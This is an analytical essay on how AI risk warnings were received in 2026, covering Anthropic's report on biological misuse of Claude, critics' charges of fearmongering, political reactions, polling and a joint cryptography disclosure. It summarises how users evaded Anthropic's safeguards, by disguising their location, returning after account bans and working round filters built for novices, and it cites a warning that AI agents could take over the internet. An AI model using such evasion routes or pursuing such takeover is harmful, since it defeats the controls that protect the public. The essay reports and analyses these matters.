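The report also described weaknesses in Anthropic's own defences. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that served the chikungunya researchers, the operator returned within days. The filters did little to impede the work on poxviruses, venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, and the people doing this work were experts studying something else. The company concluded that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it had vetted.

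### A resignation, a letter and a share offering

Two days before the report, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In its story about the report, the Florida radio station WDBO mentioned the resignation and Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public that autumn.

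On 12 September Dario Amodei published an open letter, "We must pace the frontier", urging AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI also called for a slowdown. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's safety practices. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he also warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet as soon as six months later. If no takeover has happened by March 2027, that would not refute a warning that one "could", but many listeners will probably use it to judge everything else Amodei has said.

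In July, before the letter appeared, Amodei had signed a statement by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies that asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The letter still looked like a sudden change of position to some readers. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, which introduced a French version of the letter, asked whether Amodei was changing his doctrine.

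The biology cases were probably not a response to the resignation either. Anthropic had published similar misuse reports three times in 2025, and outside experts had read this one before its release. But the public learned of the report, the resignation and the letter within five days, and some people conflated them. Honigsbaum, a historian of pandemics, discussed the five cases as part of Amodei's letter, although Anthropic had published them two days earlier. Anyone who suspected the letter was a performance therefore had reason to suspect the cases too.

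### Alarm, and how it grew in the telling

Andrew Weber, who oversaw American defences against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under President Obama, was one of the experts who read the report in advance. He told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. He wanted companies to reserve such tools for trusted researchers, as Anthropic also proposed.

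Susan Monarez, who briefly led the CDC in 2025, said the report gave real-world support to the worry that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

Both went further than Anthropic. Weber called the scientists weapons developers, while the company said it did not know whether they were. The five cases alone do not support his view, though he may have had other reasons for it, since he also said that Russia, China and North Korea were still developing biological weapons.

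Céline Gounder, an infectious-disease doctor who writes about public health, headed one part of her article "I am very, very worried." Much of her worry was that no American law had required Anthropic to build the filters or publish the cases, so a less careful company could have done neither. She quoted Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who credited Anthropic with catching and disclosing the attempts but called it serious bad news that no federal policy requires anyone to assess AI models for biological risks.

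Gounder also made one case sound worse than it was by writing that the poxvirus researcher wanted to alter the viruses to better dodge immune defences. According to Anthropic, the application was about finding the genes that allow the virus to do this and showing that removing one of them made it weaker. The knowledge could be misused, but the planned experiment was meant to weaken the virus. Katelyn Jetelina, in the essay that Portside republished, introduced the cases as proof that people were already trying to use AI to do harm, and described the venom software as a system for making toxins more harmful. Anthropic had said that the software's stated purpose was to find medicines such as painkillers.

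News outlets varied more widely. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, a CNN story, kept the company's qualification that the research "could" support weapons. Others dropped it:

- Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* told readers that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons".
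- Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* described the users as scientists creating potential biological weapons.
- Fox News' *Bioweapon threat exposed as Anthropic sounds alarm on foreign actors* (2026) had the foreign actors "plotting virus experiments" in its full headline.

Several headlines used the word "blocked", which made Anthropic's defences sound better than the company itself had described them. Someone who read only the headlines would have concluded that there was a weapons plot and that Anthropic had stopped it, but neither was established.

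### Doubts about the facts

Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, told Gounder that neither studying the viruses in these cases nor having a military connection is suspicious in itself. He said the viruses already cause disease in various parts of the world, and the US military also funds research on infections that threaten its troops. He would want to see the scientist's publications, the institution's funding and other evidence that the country had a weapons programme before judging whether a project belonged to one. Anthropic may have seen some of this evidence, but it published too little for outsiders to check.

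Koblentz thought the scientists' efforts to hide might indicate secret work or only a wish to use the best tools for their careers. A scientist in a blocked country cannot use Claude without getting around the block, so a cancer researcher there would have to disguise their location just as a weapons researcher would. A disguised location is therefore almost no evidence of weapons work. The request to keep progress reports vague is stronger evidence, since most researchers have no need for it, though some want to protect unpublished results.

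Honigsbaum also quotes Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research in California, who said more bluntly that many of the examples were "just basic research" with "scary-sounding names via the media". He was partly right about the media, but Anthropic had supplied some of the names. It titled one case study "A research program engineering highly pathogenic mammal-adapted avian influenza", although the evidence suggested only a plan in its very early phases.

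Andersen also told the journal *Science* that he objected to companies like Anthropic being able to decide whether a type of research was dangerous and "just shut it down". *Science* reported that experts were divided. In June, a biologist writing anonymously had made a similar complaint about filters that blocked simple questions. Anthropic acknowledged in an August post on its biology safeguards that such filters can hinder useful research. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

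Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, accepted that there was a risk but told Carl Zimmer of The New York Times that the net effect of chatbots on biosecurity was, for now, "modest". Zimmer added that biological weapons research was a real threat long before Anthropic existed, and that such weapons have caused very few publicly known deaths since the Second World War. Honigsbaum reports both remarks.

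Honigsbaum and Jetelina both made the familiar point that someone still has to do the laboratory work. This is a good objection to the idea that a chatbot could turn an amateur into a bioterrorist, but it applies poorly to the five cases, which involved professionals. At least two of the groups apparently had the viruses and somewhere to work on them.

For professionals, the more relevant doubt is how much Claude helped them, since they already knew the subject. The bird flu researcher seems to have gained little. The poxvirus applicant saved perhaps weeks of writing, which is useful in any kind of science but is not the same as learning how to make a weapon. Anthropic expects the help to become more valuable as models improve, which is consistent with Endy's "right now."

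### Doubts about the motive

The fearmongering charge is about honesty rather than accuracy, and it came in two versions that don't fit together well.

Honigsbaum reports that sceptics see talk of AI's dangers as a "canny marketing ploy" to justify AI companies' spending and borrowing before they sell shares. He said he was in no position to judge whether they were right. Jetelina had raised the same possibility, and also wondered whether the alarm was meant to distract people from AI's unpopular side, such as its use of natural resources and the wealth and power it gives a few people. She did not commit herself to either idea.

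Anthropic had a financial interest in looking important in September 2026 because it had a share offering ahead. But Amodei had given Congress much the same warning in 2023, so the offering cannot be why he began. Asking the industry to slow down is also an odd way to attract investors, who normally pay for growth, though a sceptic could reply that calling a product too dangerous to rush advertises its power. The timing doesn't show whether the warning was sincere, because an honest company with a share offering ahead would have published the same report in the same week. Comparing Anthropic's public warnings with what it tells investors would be a better test, since misleading investors is illegal. The suspicion of hype would be much stronger if the company told the public that the biological danger was serious but told shareholders that it was remote.

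Angela Rasmussen, a virologist who specialises in emerging coronaviruses, wrote in a post on X quoted by Honigsbaum that "AI people want you to worry about imaginary bioweapons" so that nobody would look closely at the safety of their products. She called this an attempt to evade regulation.

The report fits Rasmussen's theory that it was a diversion slightly better than the theory that it was an advertisement. Anthropic described Claude's help as limited, whereas an advertisement should have made Claude look powerful. It also wrote at length about foreign scientists evading its controls, as a company trying to shift the blame would. In a June letter to Congress, AI executives had also asked for rules on companies that sell DNA, not on AI companies. But two days after the report, Amodei called for his own industry to slow down and, by Honigsbaum's account, for the government to regulate it.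 That is hard to reconcile with a plan to avoid regulation, though giving evaluators access to the company was a voluntary step that Anthropic controlled.

The word "imaginary" was also too strong. The report described no weapon, but the research was real, and Koblentz doubted the link to a weapons programme without ruling it out.

Rasmussen (2026) developed her complaint in an October satire, *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, which retells the AI industry's recent security failures as if they had happened in virology laboratories. "Lab 1" lets one new virus escape into a competitor's laboratory and a different one reach Europe, and admits this only because the infected competitor would otherwise report it first. "Lab 2" announces that bad actors are using its viruses to develop weapons that do not exist yet, and that it has done the same but is one of the good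 guys. An imaginary passer-by grows more insistent that somebody should regulate these people. Rasmussen writes that virologists already work under institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules.

The satire shows that the most hostile critic and the most worried supporter wanted some of the same things. Rasmussen thought the danger was imaginary and Gounder thought it was serious, but both objected that AI companies were largely policing themselves. Andersen made the related objection that a company should not decide which science may go ahead. A warning about AI and biology from a public body with the power to inspect both laboratories and AI companies would answer much of this criticism, although it would have to overcome distrust of federal agencies.

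David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, published *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026) on the same day as Anthropic's report. The article was about warnings of AI doom in general. Karpf argued that the insiders giving these warnings sincerely believed them, but he saw no reason for anyone else to, since nearly all AI safety researchers also belonged to the Rationalist community, an intellectual movement with roots in Silicon Valley that has long worried about superintelligent machines. Membership of a movement is weak evidence that its claims are false, and it has no bearing on chikungunya. But Karpf's view shows that people can accept that a warning is sincere and still ignore it.

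Of these seven doubters, only Rasmussen flatly accused the companies of bad faith. Koblentz, Andersen and Endy disputed the evidence or its importance, Karpf thought the warnings were sincere, and Honigsbaum and Jetelina reported the suspicion without endorsing it. Seven people who were quoted by journalists or write newsletters don't represent the public, but their views suggest that counting sceptical articles would greatly overstate how often informed critics accuse the companies of fearmongering.

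### Virologists and "gain-of-function"

The leading sceptics were mostly virologists and public health writers, not people who resented the public health response to COVID-19. This suggests that pandemic fatigue and distrust of the CDC were not driving the scepticism. Jetelina has spent years explaining disease risks to the public, and Andersen and Rasmussen study dangerous viruses. They objected that Anthropic had misunderstood their field or was using it as a scapegoat.

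The term "gain-of-function" probably made this worse. Honigsbaum links the new debate to the suspicion that the coronavirus escaped from a Chinese laboratory whose research the United States had partly funded. That suspicion led the Trump administration to issue new rules against "dangerous" gain-of-function experiments. Andersen was the lead author of a 2020 paper that argued against a laboratory origin, and Republicans in Congress questioned him about it in 2023. After six years of denying that virologists caused the pandemic, he is unlikely to welcome an AI company describing other virologists' work as gain-of-function.

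The term is also hard to apply, as Anthropic's chikungunya case shows. The funding proposal described mutations that would enhance the virus, but the later research documents emphasised functions the virus had lost. Anthropic had some grounds to suspect that only the wording had changed, not the plan, but scientists also make weakened viruses for good reasons.

The term "gain-of-function research" may attract a different audience. People who believe that COVID-19 came from a laboratory already think that reckless virus research can kill millions, and a story about foreign scientists using an American chatbot for such research confirms it. Fox News emphasised that side of the story. Donald Trump's voters were also among those who responded best to messages about weapons of mass destruction in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues. Using the term could therefore win over some of the people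 who are put off by talk of pandemics, while antagonising the scientists whose endorsement would make the warning credible. Nobody seems to have tested this. Researchers could ask people where they think COVID-19 came from, then describe one of the five cases to one group as "gain-of-function research" and to another as "experiments on a virus".

The experience of COVID-19 shaped some of the wider scepticism about AI that month. *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026), an article in the online magazine UnHerd, likens warnings that AI could wipe out humanity to the panic over COVID-19. A warning about AI can therefore remind people of 2020 without mentioning a virus.

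## The charge of fearmongering in US politics, and how later AI warnings were received

Virologists mostly disputed the evidence in Anthropic's September 2026 report on biological misuse. Almost a year earlier, some politicians had begun accusing AI companies of frightening people on purpose.

### From "fear-mongering" to "hoax"

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes him blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls the officials meant to regulate it, but Sacks seems to have meant that Anthropic wanted rules that would hold back its smaller rivals.

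Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, as Lee explains in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Within a week, Dario Amodei had rejected the accusation and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had defended the company, as Nolan reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025).

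By September 2026 the charge of fearmongering was so familiar that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, answered it in advance. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a post about his resignation. OPB reported that the post had more than 70 million views within about a day. Conservative media disagreed about him. Fox News interviewed him on 9 September about the dangers he described, while The Daily Wire wrote of "AI hysteria" and said his "pitch" was government regulation.

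Sacks and his co-hosts on the podcast *All-In* suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that they linked it to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI models, which anyone can download. Sacks had earlier described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

On 14 September Trump published six posts on the subject. He wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he also compared the warnings to the investigation of his links to Russia and to the "Global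 Warming Scam", and accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'".

Trump mainly attacked the idea that AI would take over, and the news reports of his posts quote nothing about biology. Someone could agree with him about an AI takeover and still worry that a terrorist might use AI to make a virus. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, 77 per cent of Republicans had preferred guardrails, including some against AI-made bioweapons, to no regulation. Trump himself said that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, so he accepted that an AI company could do harm. But he also dismissed "all other things bad" that people say about AI, and a supporter who took him literally would dismiss warnings about AI and biology too.

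### The same word in February 2020

Trump had used the word "hoax" about COVID-19 at a rally in South Carolina on 28 February 2020. He said Democrats were "politicizing the coronavirus", reminded the crowd of "the impeachment hoax" and added, "And this is their new hoax."

The next day, after the government had announced a death from the virus, a reporter asked Trump whether he regretted using the word "hoax". He replied that he had meant the Democrats' attempt to blame his administration and was "certainly not" referring to the virus, because "this is very serious stuff" (American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference*, 2020). He had also just asked the media and politicians not to incite a panic. Annenberg's fact-checkers concluded in *Trump and the 'New Hoax'* (2020) that Michael Bloomberg and other Democrats were wrong to keep saying that he had called the virus a hoax.

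In 2020, Trump accepted the danger but attacked the motives of people who criticised his response. In 2026 he also rejected the danger. Both times he accused Democrats of exploiting the issue and listed it alongside the Russia investigation, presenting it to supporters as another attack on him.

The 2020 version was milder, yet even prominent politicians repeated it as a claim that the virus was fake. Supporters may have made the same mistake, though the fact-checkers did not study them. Anyone who did believe the virus was fake soon had reason to reconsider, because people around them fell ill. Supporters who believe that AI takeover is a hoax may never see such decisive evidence, because until a takeover happens, the world may look the same whether or not the danger is real.

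### Seeking regulation and evading it

Critics of AI warnings disagree about what the companies hope to gain:

| Critic | Supposed purpose of the warnings |
|---|---|
| Sacks, October 2025 | To win rules that damage start-ups |
| Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, September 2026 | To create demand for cybersecurity products |
| Sacks and his co-hosts, September 2026 | To influence the elections and resist open-source AI |
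| Trump, September 2026 | To sabotage AI and data centres, which pleases only China |
| Angela Rasmussen, virologist, September 2026 | To evade regulation by distracting people with imaginary bioweapons |

Huang made his remark at a Goldman Sachs conference, where he asked, "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to build their models, so Huang also has a commercial reason to play down the danger.

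Trump's argument undermines Sacks's. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would bankrupt Anthropic, asking for them would be a poor way to beat its rivals. But the two men may have meant different rules, since Sacks was complaining about state laws and Trump about a general slowdown.

Seeking regulation and evading it are easier to reconcile, because a company could ask for mild rules that it already follows in order to head off strict ones. This would fit both Sacks's suspicion and Rasmussen's. One can find out by looking at which bills a company supports and who would bear the cost. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026, places its heaviest duties on the largest developers, so a company trying to burden start-ups would gain little from it. One Republican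 sponsor, Scott Franklin, said it focused "only on the handful of companies" with the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

People who already distrust AI companies do not need their accusations to be consistent. They can accuse a company of regulatory capture if it warns about bioweapons and asks for a law, and of evasion if it warns without asking for one. Better wording will not solve this problem, but a warning from someone who neither sells AI nor stands to gain from a law might avoid both accusations.

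### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Congress and the administration acted despite the label. On 15 September, the day after Trump's posts, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported this as a rare case of the parties working together.

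Two weeks later Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord. On 4 October he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) describes the accord as in effect leaving the companies to police themselves. Trump said the task force would make sure America led the world in AI and would protect Americans' interests. He did not present the task force as a response to the danger he had called a hoax.

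Trump's tone was softer in November, when he told CBS that the risks of AI were manageable. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) adds that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, though it was unclear how strong they would be. Ten days later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). Even so, by early December the task force had given leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

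*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

- The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, Celeste Maloy.
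- The FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised, is the least prescriptive.

None of the three has become law. They would not override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. Sacks wanted the opposite in 2025, when he complained about state regulation.

Three Republicans and three Democrats had sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, as Trahan notes in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. Jay Obernolte, one of the Republicans, said that it would protect Americans from "catastrophic risk". He said this in July, before the "hoax" posts, so it shows that some Republicans already shared the fear, but not that they resisted the president afterwards. Hawley's push for a vote the next day is better evidence of resistance.

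Trump's change in tone may have had little to do with whether he believed the warnings. Data centres had become a major issue in the November midterm elections, and voters who dislike data centres may want limits on AI for reasons unrelated to its dangers.

### Did Republican voters turn against the warnings?

During COVID-19, Republicans and Democrats came to disagree about the disease itself. The split persisted in February 2025, when Democrats were 32 points more likely than Republicans to worry that bird flu would be the next pandemic. If the fearmongering charge had worked the same way, a similar gap should have opened over AI.

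There was no sign of one a year before the "hoax" posts. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults between 7 and 16 October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison report, and asked how risky AI would be for society.

| Group | At least somewhat risky | Highest two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 85.2% | 48.7% |
| Independents | 86.8% | 49.5% |
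| Republicans | 84.2% | 47.0% |
| Aged 18 to 25 | 89.2% | 57.4% |
| Aged 65 and over | 85.8% | 44.1% |
| Low regard for science as an authority | 88.7% | 52.9% |
| High regard for science as an authority | 82.5% | 48.4% |

Age made far more difference than party. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support federal funding for AI research (54 per cent against 45 per cent), but that is a disagreement about government spending as much as about AI.

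The last two rows come closest to showing how distrustful people see AI. Eom and colleagues measured regard for science by combining trust in scientific knowledge, deference to scientists and confidence that science benefits society. People with low regard for science were, if anything, slightly more worried about AI. The middle group was the least likely to choose the highest ratings, at 44.4 per cent, so worry did not rise steadily as regard for science fell. Still, distrusting scientists clearly did not make people relaxed about AI. They may worry because they distrust the scientists who build it, in which case they could agree that AI is dangerous and still reject a warning from Anthropic.

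The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* describes surveys from 2024 and 2025 in which Americans thought worse of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general. Their main complaint was that AI science was causing unintended consequences. Republicans and Democrats differed less about AI than about climate science or science as a whole. "AI has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet," said Dror Walter, who led the research.

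Support for AI regulation did not follow political lines either. In December 2025 Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, whether AI requires regulation. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive, but left–right ideology, trust in government and trust in technology companies made no significant difference. The United States was among the three most supportive countries.

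Lundgren and Tallberg also showed people pairs of invented proposals and asked them to choose. People were 12 percentage points more likely to pick a proposal that put safety ahead of innovation than one that did the reverse. This preference was also unrelated to ideology.

These results pool all seven countries, which seriously limits what they can show about the United States. If conservatives were less supportive than liberals in the United States but more supportive in India, the pooled figure could show no difference. Pooling also weakens the finding on trust in government, because Chinese and American respondents may mean different things by trust.

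All of this research also came before Trump's posts. It shows that AI was not a partisan issue when he called its dangers a hoax, so a partisan gap that appeared later would be easier to attribute to politics. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published in October, shows that most adults were still uneasy the month after his posts, but that could be true even if Republicans have become less worried than Democrats.

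Repeating the Wisconsin survey would show whether a gap between the parties as large as the one over COVID had opened. With about 840 people in each party group, researchers could reliably detect a change of about ten points in the difference between the parties. They would easily detect a 32-point gap but could miss a five-point one.

Republican voters had also heard mixed messages. The president called the danger a hoax in September but accepted guardrails in November. Hawley wanted a vote on AI legislation, and Fox News broadcast both Coxon's fears and a story about foreign scientists plotting with Claude. Rules on AI companies also require little of most voters, giving them less reason to take sides than COVID-19 restrictions did.

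### A warning that governments confirmed

The next major warning came from Anthropic and OpenAI together. Hashim and colleagues reported new disclosures by the two companies about cryptography on 4 December 2026, and the companies explained them a day later in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public, and did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

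The companies were careful about how much danger they claimed, saying the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They also brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

Government agencies had acted before the statement appeared. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. It too saw no immediate threat. The Record reports both responses in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

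The involvement of two governments is hard to explain if this was a publicity stunt. The NSA is part of the Trump administration, and Trump had accused Amodei of play-acting in September, so the agency had no obvious political reason to support Amodei. Its involvement does not contradict Trump's posts, which were about AI taking over the world, not AI finding flaws in encryption. But it shows that officials were willing to act on evidence from companies whose warnings the president had mocked.

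Investors reacted too. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (2026). The title refers to a *Financial Times* report that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance. Traders may have believed the warning or only expected others to sell. Either way, the fall in price is weak evidence of what the public thought.

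Pollsters have not had time to measure how the agencies' confirmation affected public belief. In principle, the effect should depend on how much people trust the agencies. Suppose a listener thinks the warning is as likely to be hype as genuine. She expects a security agency to confirm 95 per cent of genuine warnings and 5 per cent of hyped ones, so when it confirms this one, her belief rises from 50 to 95 per cent. A second listener starts with the same belief and also expects the agency to confirm 95 per cent of genuine warnings, but he thinks it is too close to the companies and would confirm 60 per cent of hyped ones. His belief rises only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61 per cent.

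If another agency with the same record checked the work independently, his belief would rise to about 71 per cent. Britain's agency relied at least partly on an American briefing, so it should persuade him less. Trust in the federal government is at record lows in Gallup's polling, so many Americans probably resemble him more than her.

Warnings about cryptography are easier to confirm than warnings about biology. An expert who sees the method can check whether a weakness is real without harming anyone, and the remedy already exists. Outsiders could not tell from Anthropic's description of its five biology cases whether the scientists intended to make weapons, and even an agency with access to all the evidence might have been unsure.

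During the smallpox campaign of 2003, officials asked nurses to trust a secret assessment that nobody outside government could check. The AI companies also kept their details secret from the public in December, but they showed them to agencies that could judge the claim and say publicly whether it was true. A government laboratory could do something similar for AI and biology by repeating a company's uplift trial and publishing the result without the dangerous details.

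### Whether one AI warning weakens the next

The Wisconsin, Annenberg and seven-country surveys asked about AI, its scientists or its regulation in general, so they did not measure whether an earlier AI warning made people trust a later one less. Annenberg found that views of AI scientists did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025, which is consistent with warnings slowly damaging the scientists' credibility, but also with warnings having no effect. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi came closest to testing this, but they included no second warning from the same source.

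Research on tornado warnings suggests that any loss from false alarms would be moderate. It may also depend on whether people connect the warnings. Someone who thinks of "AI companies" as a single speaker could trust the cryptography statement less because of an exaggerated claim about bioweapons, while someone who judges each claim separately would not, and might not remember who made the earlier one.

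Amodei's September letter warned that AI agents could take over the internet between March and September 2027. Researchers could use that period to study, as it happens, whether a warning that doesn't come true makes people doubt other warnings. They could ask the same few thousand people, before and after the period, how far they believe Amodei and how far they believe a biology warning from another company. If no takeover happens and people lose faith only in Amodei, the damage is limited to him. If they also believe the other company less, his warning has weakened the other one.

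The researchers would have to ask what people remembered of the September letter, since those who never heard of it cannot hold it against Amodei. They would also have to ask about the cryptography statement, because people who know that governments confirmed it may trust him more by 2027, even if they think he was wrong about the internet.
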